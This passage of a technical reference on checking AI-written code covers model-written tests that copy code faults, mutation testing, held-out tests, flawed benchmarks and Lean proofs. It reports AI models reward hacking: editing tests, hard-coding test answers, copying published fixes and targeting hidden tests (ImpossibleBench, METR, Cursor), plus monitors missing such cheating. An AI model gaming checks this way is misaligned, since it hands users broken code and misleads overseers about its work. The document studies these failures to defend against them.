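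Nair and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a benchmark's reference specification for the area of a triangle. Because of how the formula groups its conditions, it requires nothing unless the base is zero, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. The model had written a correct specification, so comparing it with the reference would have revealed a disagreement caused by the reference's error. Running one example on the formula that people read would have exposed either mistake. The example would have to be a right answer for the first mistake and a wrong answer for the triangle.

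## Who writes the tests, and what they are allowed to see

Testing a formula on an example exposes a mistake only if the example's answer is right. The same is true of ordinary tests, which were the main check on the code for nearly all the practitioners Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed.

### Where the expected answer comes from

The easiest way to write a test is to run the function and copy down what it returns. For the version of `common` that keeps repeats, this produces the test that expects `[2, 2]`. Such a test passes even if the function is wrong. Programmers write these tests on purpose, as *regression tests*, because they fail when a later change alters the function's behaviour. A test gives evidence that the behaviour was right to begin with only if the expected answer comes from somewhere other than the code, such as the request, a person who knows the business, a published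 standard or a second program.

A model can copy the code's behaviour into its tests without running the code, by reading it, working out what it would return and recording that as the expected answer. Expected answers are a weak point for models even when there is no code to copy. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from the task descriptions in seven sets of exercises, and the researchers examined each wrong test by hand. In every set, about 80% or more of the wrong tests had a wrong expected answer, and the rest had an invalid input.

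### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, use the term *error propagation* for a fault in generated code that reappears as a wrong expectation in the tests generated after it. To get faulty programs for measuring it, they had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python exercises, HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140), the last of which has tasks that often need outside libraries and are closer to real work. They kept solutions that gave a wrong answer on at least one of the exercise's own tests, but dropped any that crashed or failed more than half of those tests. If several solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults in the final set were hard to catch.

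The models then wrote tests in fresh sessions, where they saw the task description alone, the faulty code alone, or both. In another condition, which imitates how people use coding assistants, the request for tests came right after the faulty program in the same conversation. The models could repair tests that did not run, but not tests that ran and failed. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

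Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, compared with writing tests from the description alone:

| Model | Fresh session, shown description and code | Same conversation that produced the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
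| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The two columns are close, so opening a fresh session helps little if someone pastes the code into it. Tests written from both the description and the code caught only 1.9 points more on average than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

Asking for more reasoning did not help either. The researchers had the models summarise the code before testing it, reason step by step, or question their own tests and correct them. On average, the share of faults caught was 13 to 16 points lower with each method than with the description alone.

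Neither the number of tests nor line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work and 4,374 from the description, but the smaller set caught more faults. Its line coverage was 97.3% with the description alone and 97.4% in the conversation that had produced the code.

The likely explanation is that models that saw the code often wrote tests that expected the wrong outputs. Konstantinou and colleagues say that a test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the correct one return different outputs, and *detects* the fault only if it also expects the correct output. Any test that runs `common` on `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` triggers the fault with repeats, but a test that expects `[2, 2]` does not detect it. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest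 faults but detected the most. The researchers did not check the expected outputs directly, so they offer wrong expected outputs only as a probable cause.

A repeat of the experiment on MBPP used descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made vaguer. Tests written from these descriptions still caught more faults than tests written with the code in view, by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

### What a passing test is worth

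Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, 100 of them are faulty, and correct functions always pass their tests. With the rates from the study:

| | Tests after the code | Tests from the description alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions caught | 14 | 25 |
| Faulty functions that pass | 86 | 75 |
| All functions that pass | 986 | 975 |
| Share of passing functions that are faulty | 8.7% | 7.7% |

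Hiding the code from the test writer nearly doubles the number of faults caught, but a function that passes is only slightly more likely to be correct than an untested one. Without any tests, 10% of accepted functions would be faulty. To reduce that to 1%, the tests would have to catch 91 of every 100 faults.

Real tests probably do better than this, because the study left out the faults that are easy to catch. Its tasks were also short, and its models were small or several generations old. But it used only faulty programs, so it does not show how often each kind of test rejects correct code. The calculation assumes that tests never do. In practice, a test with a wrong expected answer does reject correct code, and an agent told to make the tests pass may then break the code.

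### Tests that keep a fault in place

A wrong test continues to do harm after someone adds it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed such tests through the history of three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in the code of 145 accepted changes and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and some other test could catch. They then gave a model the old code, the faulty new code and the diff between them, and had it write tests for the change.

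The researchers sorted the tests by running each one on the faulty code and the correct code. Applied to the version of `common` that returns repeats, their four categories look like this:

| Test | Faulty code | Correct code | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2]` | fails | passes | Fault-revealing |
| `common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]` | passes | fails | Fault-enforcing |
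| `common([1, 2], [2, 3]) == [2]` | passes | passes | Weak |
| `common([1, 2], [2, 3]) == [3]` | fails | fails | Invalid |

Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests enforced the planted fault, depending on the project, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Even the lower figures overstate what existing tools would achieve. As in those tools, the model revised each test until it passed on the code it was given, here for up to six rounds. A test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault, so the revealing tests were all among those that still failed after the last round. Existing tools discard these tests, but the researchers kept them.

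After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so. When the researchers put the faults from many changes into one copy of a project, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of those faults. When someone corrects a fault, the test that enforces it fails on correct code, and a developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. An AI agent in the same position could easily undo the correction.

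The planted faults stand in for real ones, and the model had no description of what each change was meant to do. Models do much better when they have that information. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model that saw the description of a bug and the code that fixed it wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught 5. The comparison is uneven because people had written the existing tests without knowing about the bugs, but it suggests that a model can write a good test once it knows the correct behaviour.

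### Misreadings that separate sessions share

Hiding the code stops a model from copying the code's mistakes into the tests, but the model can still make the same mistake in both. If the request for `common` only mentions "common elements", one session may write code that keeps repeats, and another may write a test that requires them without seeing the code. In some of Richter and Papadakis's exercises, all of a model's programs made the same mistake, and a test from another session would probably have contained it too.

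Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, compared the errors in programming contest solutions written by models and by people. The models' errors clustered much more tightly than the people's. The models' solutions easily passed tests that the models had written, but did substantially worse on the contests' official tests. The three models that wrote the tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may write better tests.

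Writing more tests helps less than it seems to, because tests tend to catch the same bugs. Let *p* be the chance that one test catches a given bug, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between tests, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always succeed or fail together. Ma and colleagues estimate that *n* tests are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. However many tests a team adds, the chance of catching the bug then levels off at about:

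1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*)

Suppose each test has a 10% chance of catching the bug (*p* = 0.1) and the correlation between tests, *ρ*, is also 0.1. The chance that at least one test catches the bug then reaches 62% with 100 tests and can't exceed 65% however many are added, whereas 100 independent tests would catch it almost every time. In the researchers' experiments, detection also leveled off below 100% as they added random inputs, even though a correct program had supplied all the expected answers.

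Separate human authors have the same difficulty. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-launch decision program from the same specification, without talking to one another. Each program was very reliable, but across a million test cases, more than one program failed on the same case substantially more often than independence would predict. Supporters of the method replied that a stricter development process would keep the failures independent.

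In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But on 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

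The largest group of failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, these programs wrongly answer that the points do not fit. The specification was clear enough on this, but different agents made the same mistake in different languages. If a model also made this mistake when computing a test's expected answers, the faulty programs would pass. A smaller group of failures came from ambiguity about how to compare angles when numbers are rounded.

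Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed 419 times and the worst single program 10,469 times. Voting removes a mistake unless most of the group share it.

### Whether a different model helps

Evidence suggests that using a second company's model to write the tests helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if programs failed independently, then measured how much of that gain voting achieved. Voting achieved 27% of the gain with three programs from the same model and 44% with programs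 from different models. Changing the programming language made a smaller difference, and prompts that asked for unconventional solutions made almost none.

No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97 in votes of three, while GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone. The problems were clearly worded and each had one correct behaviour, so models would probably agree on wrong answers more often when requests are vague. The experiment measured voting among programs and didn't include writing tests, but a test's expected answer is also an attempt to solve the problem, so similar limits probably apply.

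*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 30 pieces of work by one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. The work included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. A different model may notice different errors, or GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study has a single author, who excluded some sessions after checking his records, and it needs repeating.

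Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found a hint of the same pattern across companies. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was only 46 questions. Neither paper tested code.

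Using a different model helps least when none of the models has learned the rule. Another of the five functions in Zietsman's planted-bug reviews was supposed to enforce the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, may not be listed as the main diagnosis. All four models, from three model families, missed this bug in every review, but the written scenario that stated the rule caught it. In an earlier experiment, Zietsman had to rewrite the functions' descriptions because the originals stated the rules, which gave the reviewing model something to check the code against. Including the rules is a flaw in an experiment on unaided review, but teams should include them in practice.

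### A working order

These results suggest an order of work, although no study has tested the whole sequence:

1. **Settle some answers outside the model.** A person writes or approves the expected answers for a few inputs, or takes them from a published standard, an old program or worked examples from the business. The inputs should include those on which the request could mean two things. For `common`, the person decides that `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` give `[2]`, and whether the result must be in order.
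2. **Write the tests before the code.** A model receives the request and the approved answers in a fresh session and writes the remaining tests. If an implementation already exists, the model does not see it.
3. **Write the code in another session.** If the budget allows a second model, it should be a strong one.
4. **Settle failures from the request.** When the code fails a test, the approved answers or the person who made the request decide which is wrong. A model may repair a test that does not run, but it may not change an expected answer to match what the code returned.

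Testers who can't see the code may miss useful inputs. If a fast version of `common` switches to a different method for lists longer than 1,000 elements, a tester who has read the code will try a list of 1,001. One session can read the code and propose inputs while another, which can't see the code, supplies the expected answers. A person can then check the answers for the few inputs that matter most. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) used a similar split in an experiment, taking inputs from existing tests and asking a model to write the expected answers from the task description, without showing it the faulty program.

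## Measuring a test suite, and catching code that only passes the tests

A team needs to know how many mistakes its tests would catch. Programmers have two standard measures. *Coverage* is the share of the program that the tests run. *Mutation testing* plants small faults in the program and counts how many make a test fail.

### Coverage and planted faults

Suppose a model's implementation of `common` is the short program that served as a reference model earlier:

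```
def common(a, b):
    result = []
    for x in a:
        if x in b and x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The test `common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]` runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. *Branch coverage*, which requires each condition to come out both true and false, is also 100%, because the `if` condition is false for 1 and true for 2 and 3. But the test still passes if `and x not in result`, the part that prevents repeats, is deleted, because no number occurs twice in the first list.

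A mutation testing tool makes changes like this automatically, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy. The altered copies are *mutants*, and a test *kills* a mutant by failing on it. Here are four mutants of the condition, with the results they return:

| Change | `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` | `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` |
|---|---|---|
| None | `[2, 3]` | `[2]` |
| `x in b` becomes `x not in b` | `[1]` | `[1]` |
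| `and` becomes `or` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 2]` |
| `x in b and` deleted | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2]` |
| `and x not in result` deleted | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 2]` |

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that some test could kill

The test on the first pair of lists kills three of the four mutants, a score of 75%, and the test on the second pair kills all four. The score leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original, because no test can kill them. For example, swapping the two halves of the condition changes the text of the program but none of its results.

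Neither measure checks that the expected answers are right. Suppose the model left out the check for repeats and wrote a test that expects `[2, 2]` for the second pair. That test runs every line and kills both mutants, since reversing the condition returns `[1]` and removing it returns `[1, 2, 2]`. The suite scores 100% on both measures but fails every correct program.

### Whether the scores predict which bugs the tests find

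Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, tested both measures on 318 Java functions with real bugs from Defects4J. They used eleven models from 2025 or earlier and ran two of them both with and without reasoning, for 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one set of tests from the buggy version of each function and another from the corrected version, 101,123 tests in all. A bug counted as found if at least one test failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one.

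When the models had seen the corrected code, the scores were useful for comparing models. Across the 13 settings, a small sample, average branch coverage and average mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs found, compared with 0.62 for line coverage. Among test suites from the same model, the correlation between coverage and bugs found was typically below 0.2, and the correlation for mutation scores was only slightly higher.

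When the models had seen the buggy code, coverage was a poor measure of test quality in every comparison. Mutation testing could not be used because it requires every test to pass at the start, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

One of the functions compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to the same three letters stored in another of Java's text types, but the buggy version treats them as different. A model wrote a test expecting "equal" when it was shown the corrected code, but expected "not equal" for the same input when it was shown the buggy code, another case of error propagation.

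So these scores can help a team choose a model to write regression tests. They are of little use to a person approving tests in place of code, who needs to know whether a particular suite would catch a bug in a particular function.

Human developers wrote the buggy code in that study, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* covers the case where models write both the code and the tests. Five models wrote 233,300 short Python programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded 43,272 of the faulty programs as easy to catch, then kept the one that was hardest to catch for each task and model, which left 6,066. For each of these, they drew small suites at random from a pool of AI-written tests until a suite matched the whole pool on line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

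Suites chosen for line coverage triggered the fault, by making the program give a wrong output, in 32.9% of cases, compared with 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score. But only 1% to 2% of the faults made a test fail. In nearly all the other cases, the test ran the faulty behaviour and still passed.

The researchers then tried the split described earlier. They kept the inputs that had triggered a fault and replaced the expected answers with ones written from the task description alone. In the best of 20 combinations of model and exercise set, the share of hard faults detected rose from 1% to 28.6%. The average gain was 6.6 percentage points, and one combination got worse.

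The gain appeared only in suites chosen by mutation score. The researchers explain this by noting that new expected answers don't change which lines the tests run. But the result needs checking, because the suites chosen for coverage had triggered just as many faults, so better answers should have helped them too.

Mutation testing is still a good way to find questions the tests leave open. The mutant of `common` that survived the first test shows that nobody has yet specified how to handle repeats. A person can answer that from the request, and the answer becomes a new test.

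### Code fitted to the tests

So far the wrong code has passed by accident. A model that is told to make the tests pass can also write code that does only that. The program with two memorized answers from the start of this reference might look like this:

```
def common(a, b):
    if a == [1, 2, 3]:
        return [2, 3]
    return [2]
```

The two example tests run every line, and changing any constant makes one of them fail, so coverage and mutation score are both perfect even though the program is useless.

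Getting a good score without doing the task is called *reward hacking*. It is hard to count in ordinary work because somebody has to decide whether each passing program is genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by taking coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the task description. For `common`, this might mean changing the first test to expect `[2, 4]`. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes has violated the description. The instructions told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

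These are the rates at which models passed when one expected value had been changed, on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real changes to large Python projects:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

On short programming puzzles, where the model worked on a single file without tools, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. All these models date from 2025. The rates are high partly because the models could not pass the tests honestly. In normal work most tests are right, so a model has less reason to cheat.

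The Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. A program can easily check for some signs of cheating, so nobody has to read the whole implementation. These signs include changes to test files, constants in the code that match values in the tests, altered comparison rules, and functions that return different outputs for the same input.

*Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the instructions warned against cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it.

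Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking is far more common in newer models than in older ones, although OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase. In its tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% under the usual conditions and 82.0% under stricter ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Hyrax (2026) reports that 63% of that model's successes in Cursor's study came from finding the published fix, either in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

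The two results measure cheating under different conditions. Anthropic's problems could not be solved honestly, while Cursor's had published answers that models could find, and more capable models are better at finding them. Part of the drop in Cursor's study may also come from models losing access to documentation that a programmer could legitimately look up.

### How cheating changes a measurement

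METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. It usually measures a model by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. According to METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. Some of the attempts targeted the hidden tests and the hidden code containing the expected answer.

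| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

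A company that relied on passing tests alone would have seen only the last row of the table. METR could tell the rows apart only because it checked how the model had passed the tests.

### The compiler that passed 99% of its tests

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger program that nobody wrote by hand. Carlini, an Anthropic researcher and one of the three people behind ImpossibleBench, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. In two weeks, for almost $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

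*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by a developer of Lean, claims that the compiler "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite" and will not generalize. The essay gives no example, and Lean's developers have an interest in persuading people that tests are not enough. Carlini doesn't mention hard-coded values, but he admits to a related shortcut, where he says Claude "simply cheats". On x86 processors, Linux needs some start-up code in an old 16-bit format that fits within 32 kilobytes. Claude's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler passes that part to GCC, the established C compiler.

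The claim that the compiler will not generalize is too strong, because it also builds large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the FFmpeg video tools. These builds are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem, though, because real projects had become targets too. Once the test suites were nearly all passing, Carlini set the agents to work on projects including SQLite and Redis. He says the compiler builds many projects but not all, and gives no rate for programs the agents had never tried.

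Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), and Simon Willison's summary describes him as generally impressed. Code can be impressive overall and still contain a few values copied from the tests. Running both compilers on many newly generated C programs and comparing the results would be a better check for this than an opinion of the code. The essay acknowledges that property-based testing would probably catch this kind of cheating.

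Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He writes that the checker must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks on every change. The agents also got stuck on the Linux kernel, because all 16 kept finding and fixing the same bug. He solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, Claude's compiler had mishandled something in that selection, so different agents could work on bugs in different files.

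### Keeping the tests out of reach

The simplest defence is to let the model read the tests but not change them. When Zhong and colleagues did this, models did as well on the ordinary tasks as they had with full access. The restriction reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing the tests. A model could still write code that recognises the tests.

Hiding the tests does stop that, since a model can't memorize answers it hasn't seen. Cheating on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero when the tests were hidden. Scores on the ordinary tasks also fell, because a model learns from the failing tests it can see. A team can keep most of the benefit of visible tests by showing the model some of them and holding back the rest, which are called *held-out tests*. StrongDM, the company with the rule against hand-written code, does something similar with scenarios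 that its coding agents can't see.

The METR results show that held-out tests have to be out of the model's reach. If the tests are in a file that the model's process can read, or on a machine that runs the model's code, a capable model may find them. It is safer to copy the finished program to a separate machine and run the held-out tests there.

A second language model can check for cheating. In ImpossibleBench, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on larger projects, where not having to read the code would help most. A monitor is a useful extra check, but it misses too much to replace held-out tests.

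### Comparing visible and held-out results

A held-out test gives more information when the team compares it with the visible ones:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Suppose a person has approved 40 examples for `common`, and a program picks 20 at random to show the model and holds back the rest. Code that just stores those 20 answers passes all of them and perhaps 2 of the others, a gap of 90 percentage points. Code that works in general passes about the same share of each group. The random choice matters because if someone holds back the difficult examples, code that works in general will show a gap too.

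A small gap doesn't mean the code is right. If none of the 40 examples has a list longer than 1,000 elements, a fault that appears only in longer lists won't show up in either group.

The number of held-out tests also matters. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs like those tested, the chance that it passes *n* held-out tests anyway is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A program that fails on one input in ten passes 20 random tests about 12% of the time, but almost never passes 100. To be 95% confident that a program fails on fewer than 1% of inputs, a team needs about 300 random tests in a row to pass.

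Reviewers don't have to approve 300 examples by hand if the inputs are generated, because a property or a reference model checks the output for each one. The memorized version of `common` would fail the earlier property-based test within a few tries, provided the generator picks its numbers from a small range. The generator should also choose new inputs each time, because the model can learn fixed inputs like any other visible test. None of the studies above measured how often generated inputs catch code that was fitted to tests, so the case for them rests on this reasoning and on their record with ordinary bugs.

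If the team tells the model which held-out test failed and lets it try again, that test is no longer held out. It is safer to report only that something failed and have a person or a separate model work out from the request what the code got wrong. Repeated attempts can increase cheating even when the model can see the tests from the start. In ImpossibleBench, giving models several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

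### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail programs that do what the user asked. SWE-bench Verified shows how common this can be even after careful review. Models had to fix a bug from its description, and hidden tests decided whether they had succeeded. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, with three checking each one, and kept the 500 that seemed fair.

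Later, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The true share could be higher because the audit left out the problems that o3 solved consistently.

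In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the model hadn't been told to use that name, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. For example, one problem described a single missing answer in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

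A similar test for `common` would fail if the result is `[3, 2]` instead of `[2, 3]`, even though the request doesn't specify an order. Another would also require the function to accept three lists.

Tests like these are easier to pass for a model that was trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. A team should therefore be suspicious when a program passes a test that most correct programs fail.

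OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates the share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that left out what the tests required or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which is the fault that matters most to someone who doesn't read the code. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, a larger disagreement than for any other fault.

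The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro before the audit. If the broken 30% of tasks had all been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been about 70%, so some of them must have been passable through weak tests, lucky guesses or copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

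A company's own tests have probably had less scrutiny than these benchmarks. An agent that works with them will eventually encounter a test that contradicts the request, a conflict that ImpossibleBench creates on purpose. The agent's response depends a good deal on its instructions. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a looser prompt and in 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same prompt reduced o3's rate only to 33%.

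In the larger projects, instructions alone did less to reduce cheating, but it helped to let models end the task by reporting that it needed a person. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Scores on ordinary tasks dropped slightly, and a person has to settle each report.

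## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it leaves out

A proof covers all the allowed inputs, so a program can't cheat by storing the answers, as it could with 40 tests, because it can't store an answer for every possible input. A person who accepts a proof without reading it still relies on the program that checked it and on the statement it proves.

### How a checker accepts a proof that nobody reads

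In Lean, a proof is an expression, and checking it is a calculation. Here is a small theorem about the lists that `common` receives:

```
theorem swap (x : Int) (a b : List Int)
    (h : x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b) : x ∈ b ∧ x ∈ a := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement. It assumes that `x` is in `a` and in `b`, names this assumption `h`, and claims that `x` is in `b` and in `a`. The part after `:=` is the proof. Lean's *kernel*, the component that checks proofs, works through it as follows:

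1. By assumption, `h` proves "`x` is in `a` and `x` is in `b`".
2. `h.2` takes the second half of `h`, so it proves that `x` is in `b`. `h.1` proves that `x` is in `a`.
3. The angle brackets join two proofs with "and", so the whole expression proves "`x` is in `b` and `x` is in `a`".
4. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

The expression `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` would prove the two halves in the wrong order, and the kernel would reject it. Proofs about real programs have many thousands of steps, but each step applies a fixed rule to a definition, an earlier theorem or an *axiom*, a statement the checker accepts without proof.

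The result of the check depends only on the statement and the expression, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or an AI model wrote the proof. People usually produce these expressions with *tactics*, commands that search for the steps, instead of writing them by hand. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, compares the search to chess. The search can reach dead ends and go back without affecting the result, as long as the finished argument passes. An engineer at zkSecurity with about ten years in program verification thinks that reading Lean proofs is probably becoming an obsolete skill.

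*We have proof automation now* (2026), a post by the cryptography engineer Adam Langley on his blog ImperialViolet, gives two reasons why the contents of a proof still matter a little. A team that changes its code has to adapt the proofs, and checking a very complicated proof can exhaust the computer's memory.

Lean's kernel is a few thousand lines long, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura. A person could audit all of it. Other programmers have written independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, and if one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, that points to a bug in one of them. Dafny and Verus instead pass the problem to a solver, a large program that answers whether a formula can be true, so their users have to trust both the solver and the translation into its input.

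Small kernels can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, according to the Lean team's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Anything follows from `False`, so until the team fixed the bug, someone could have used it to "prove" that any program was correct. The team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

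As models get better at searching for any expression the kernel accepts, they become more likely to find a bug in the kernel instead of a proof. De Moura (2026), in the slides *Lean*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao making this point about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

### What AI models can prove in 2026

Langley cites the seL4 team's finding that they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. AI models have reduced that cost sharply, as four projects show:

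| Project | What the proof covers | Time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Compressed data decompresses to the original | About a week | Little guidance |
| Radix | A small programming language and five compiler optimizations | A weekend | No code |
| Move borrow checker | A check that programs for blockchains use references to data safely | 27 working days | New proof strategies |
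| Zstandard table | Four properties of a lookup table | About 20 minutes | The original code |

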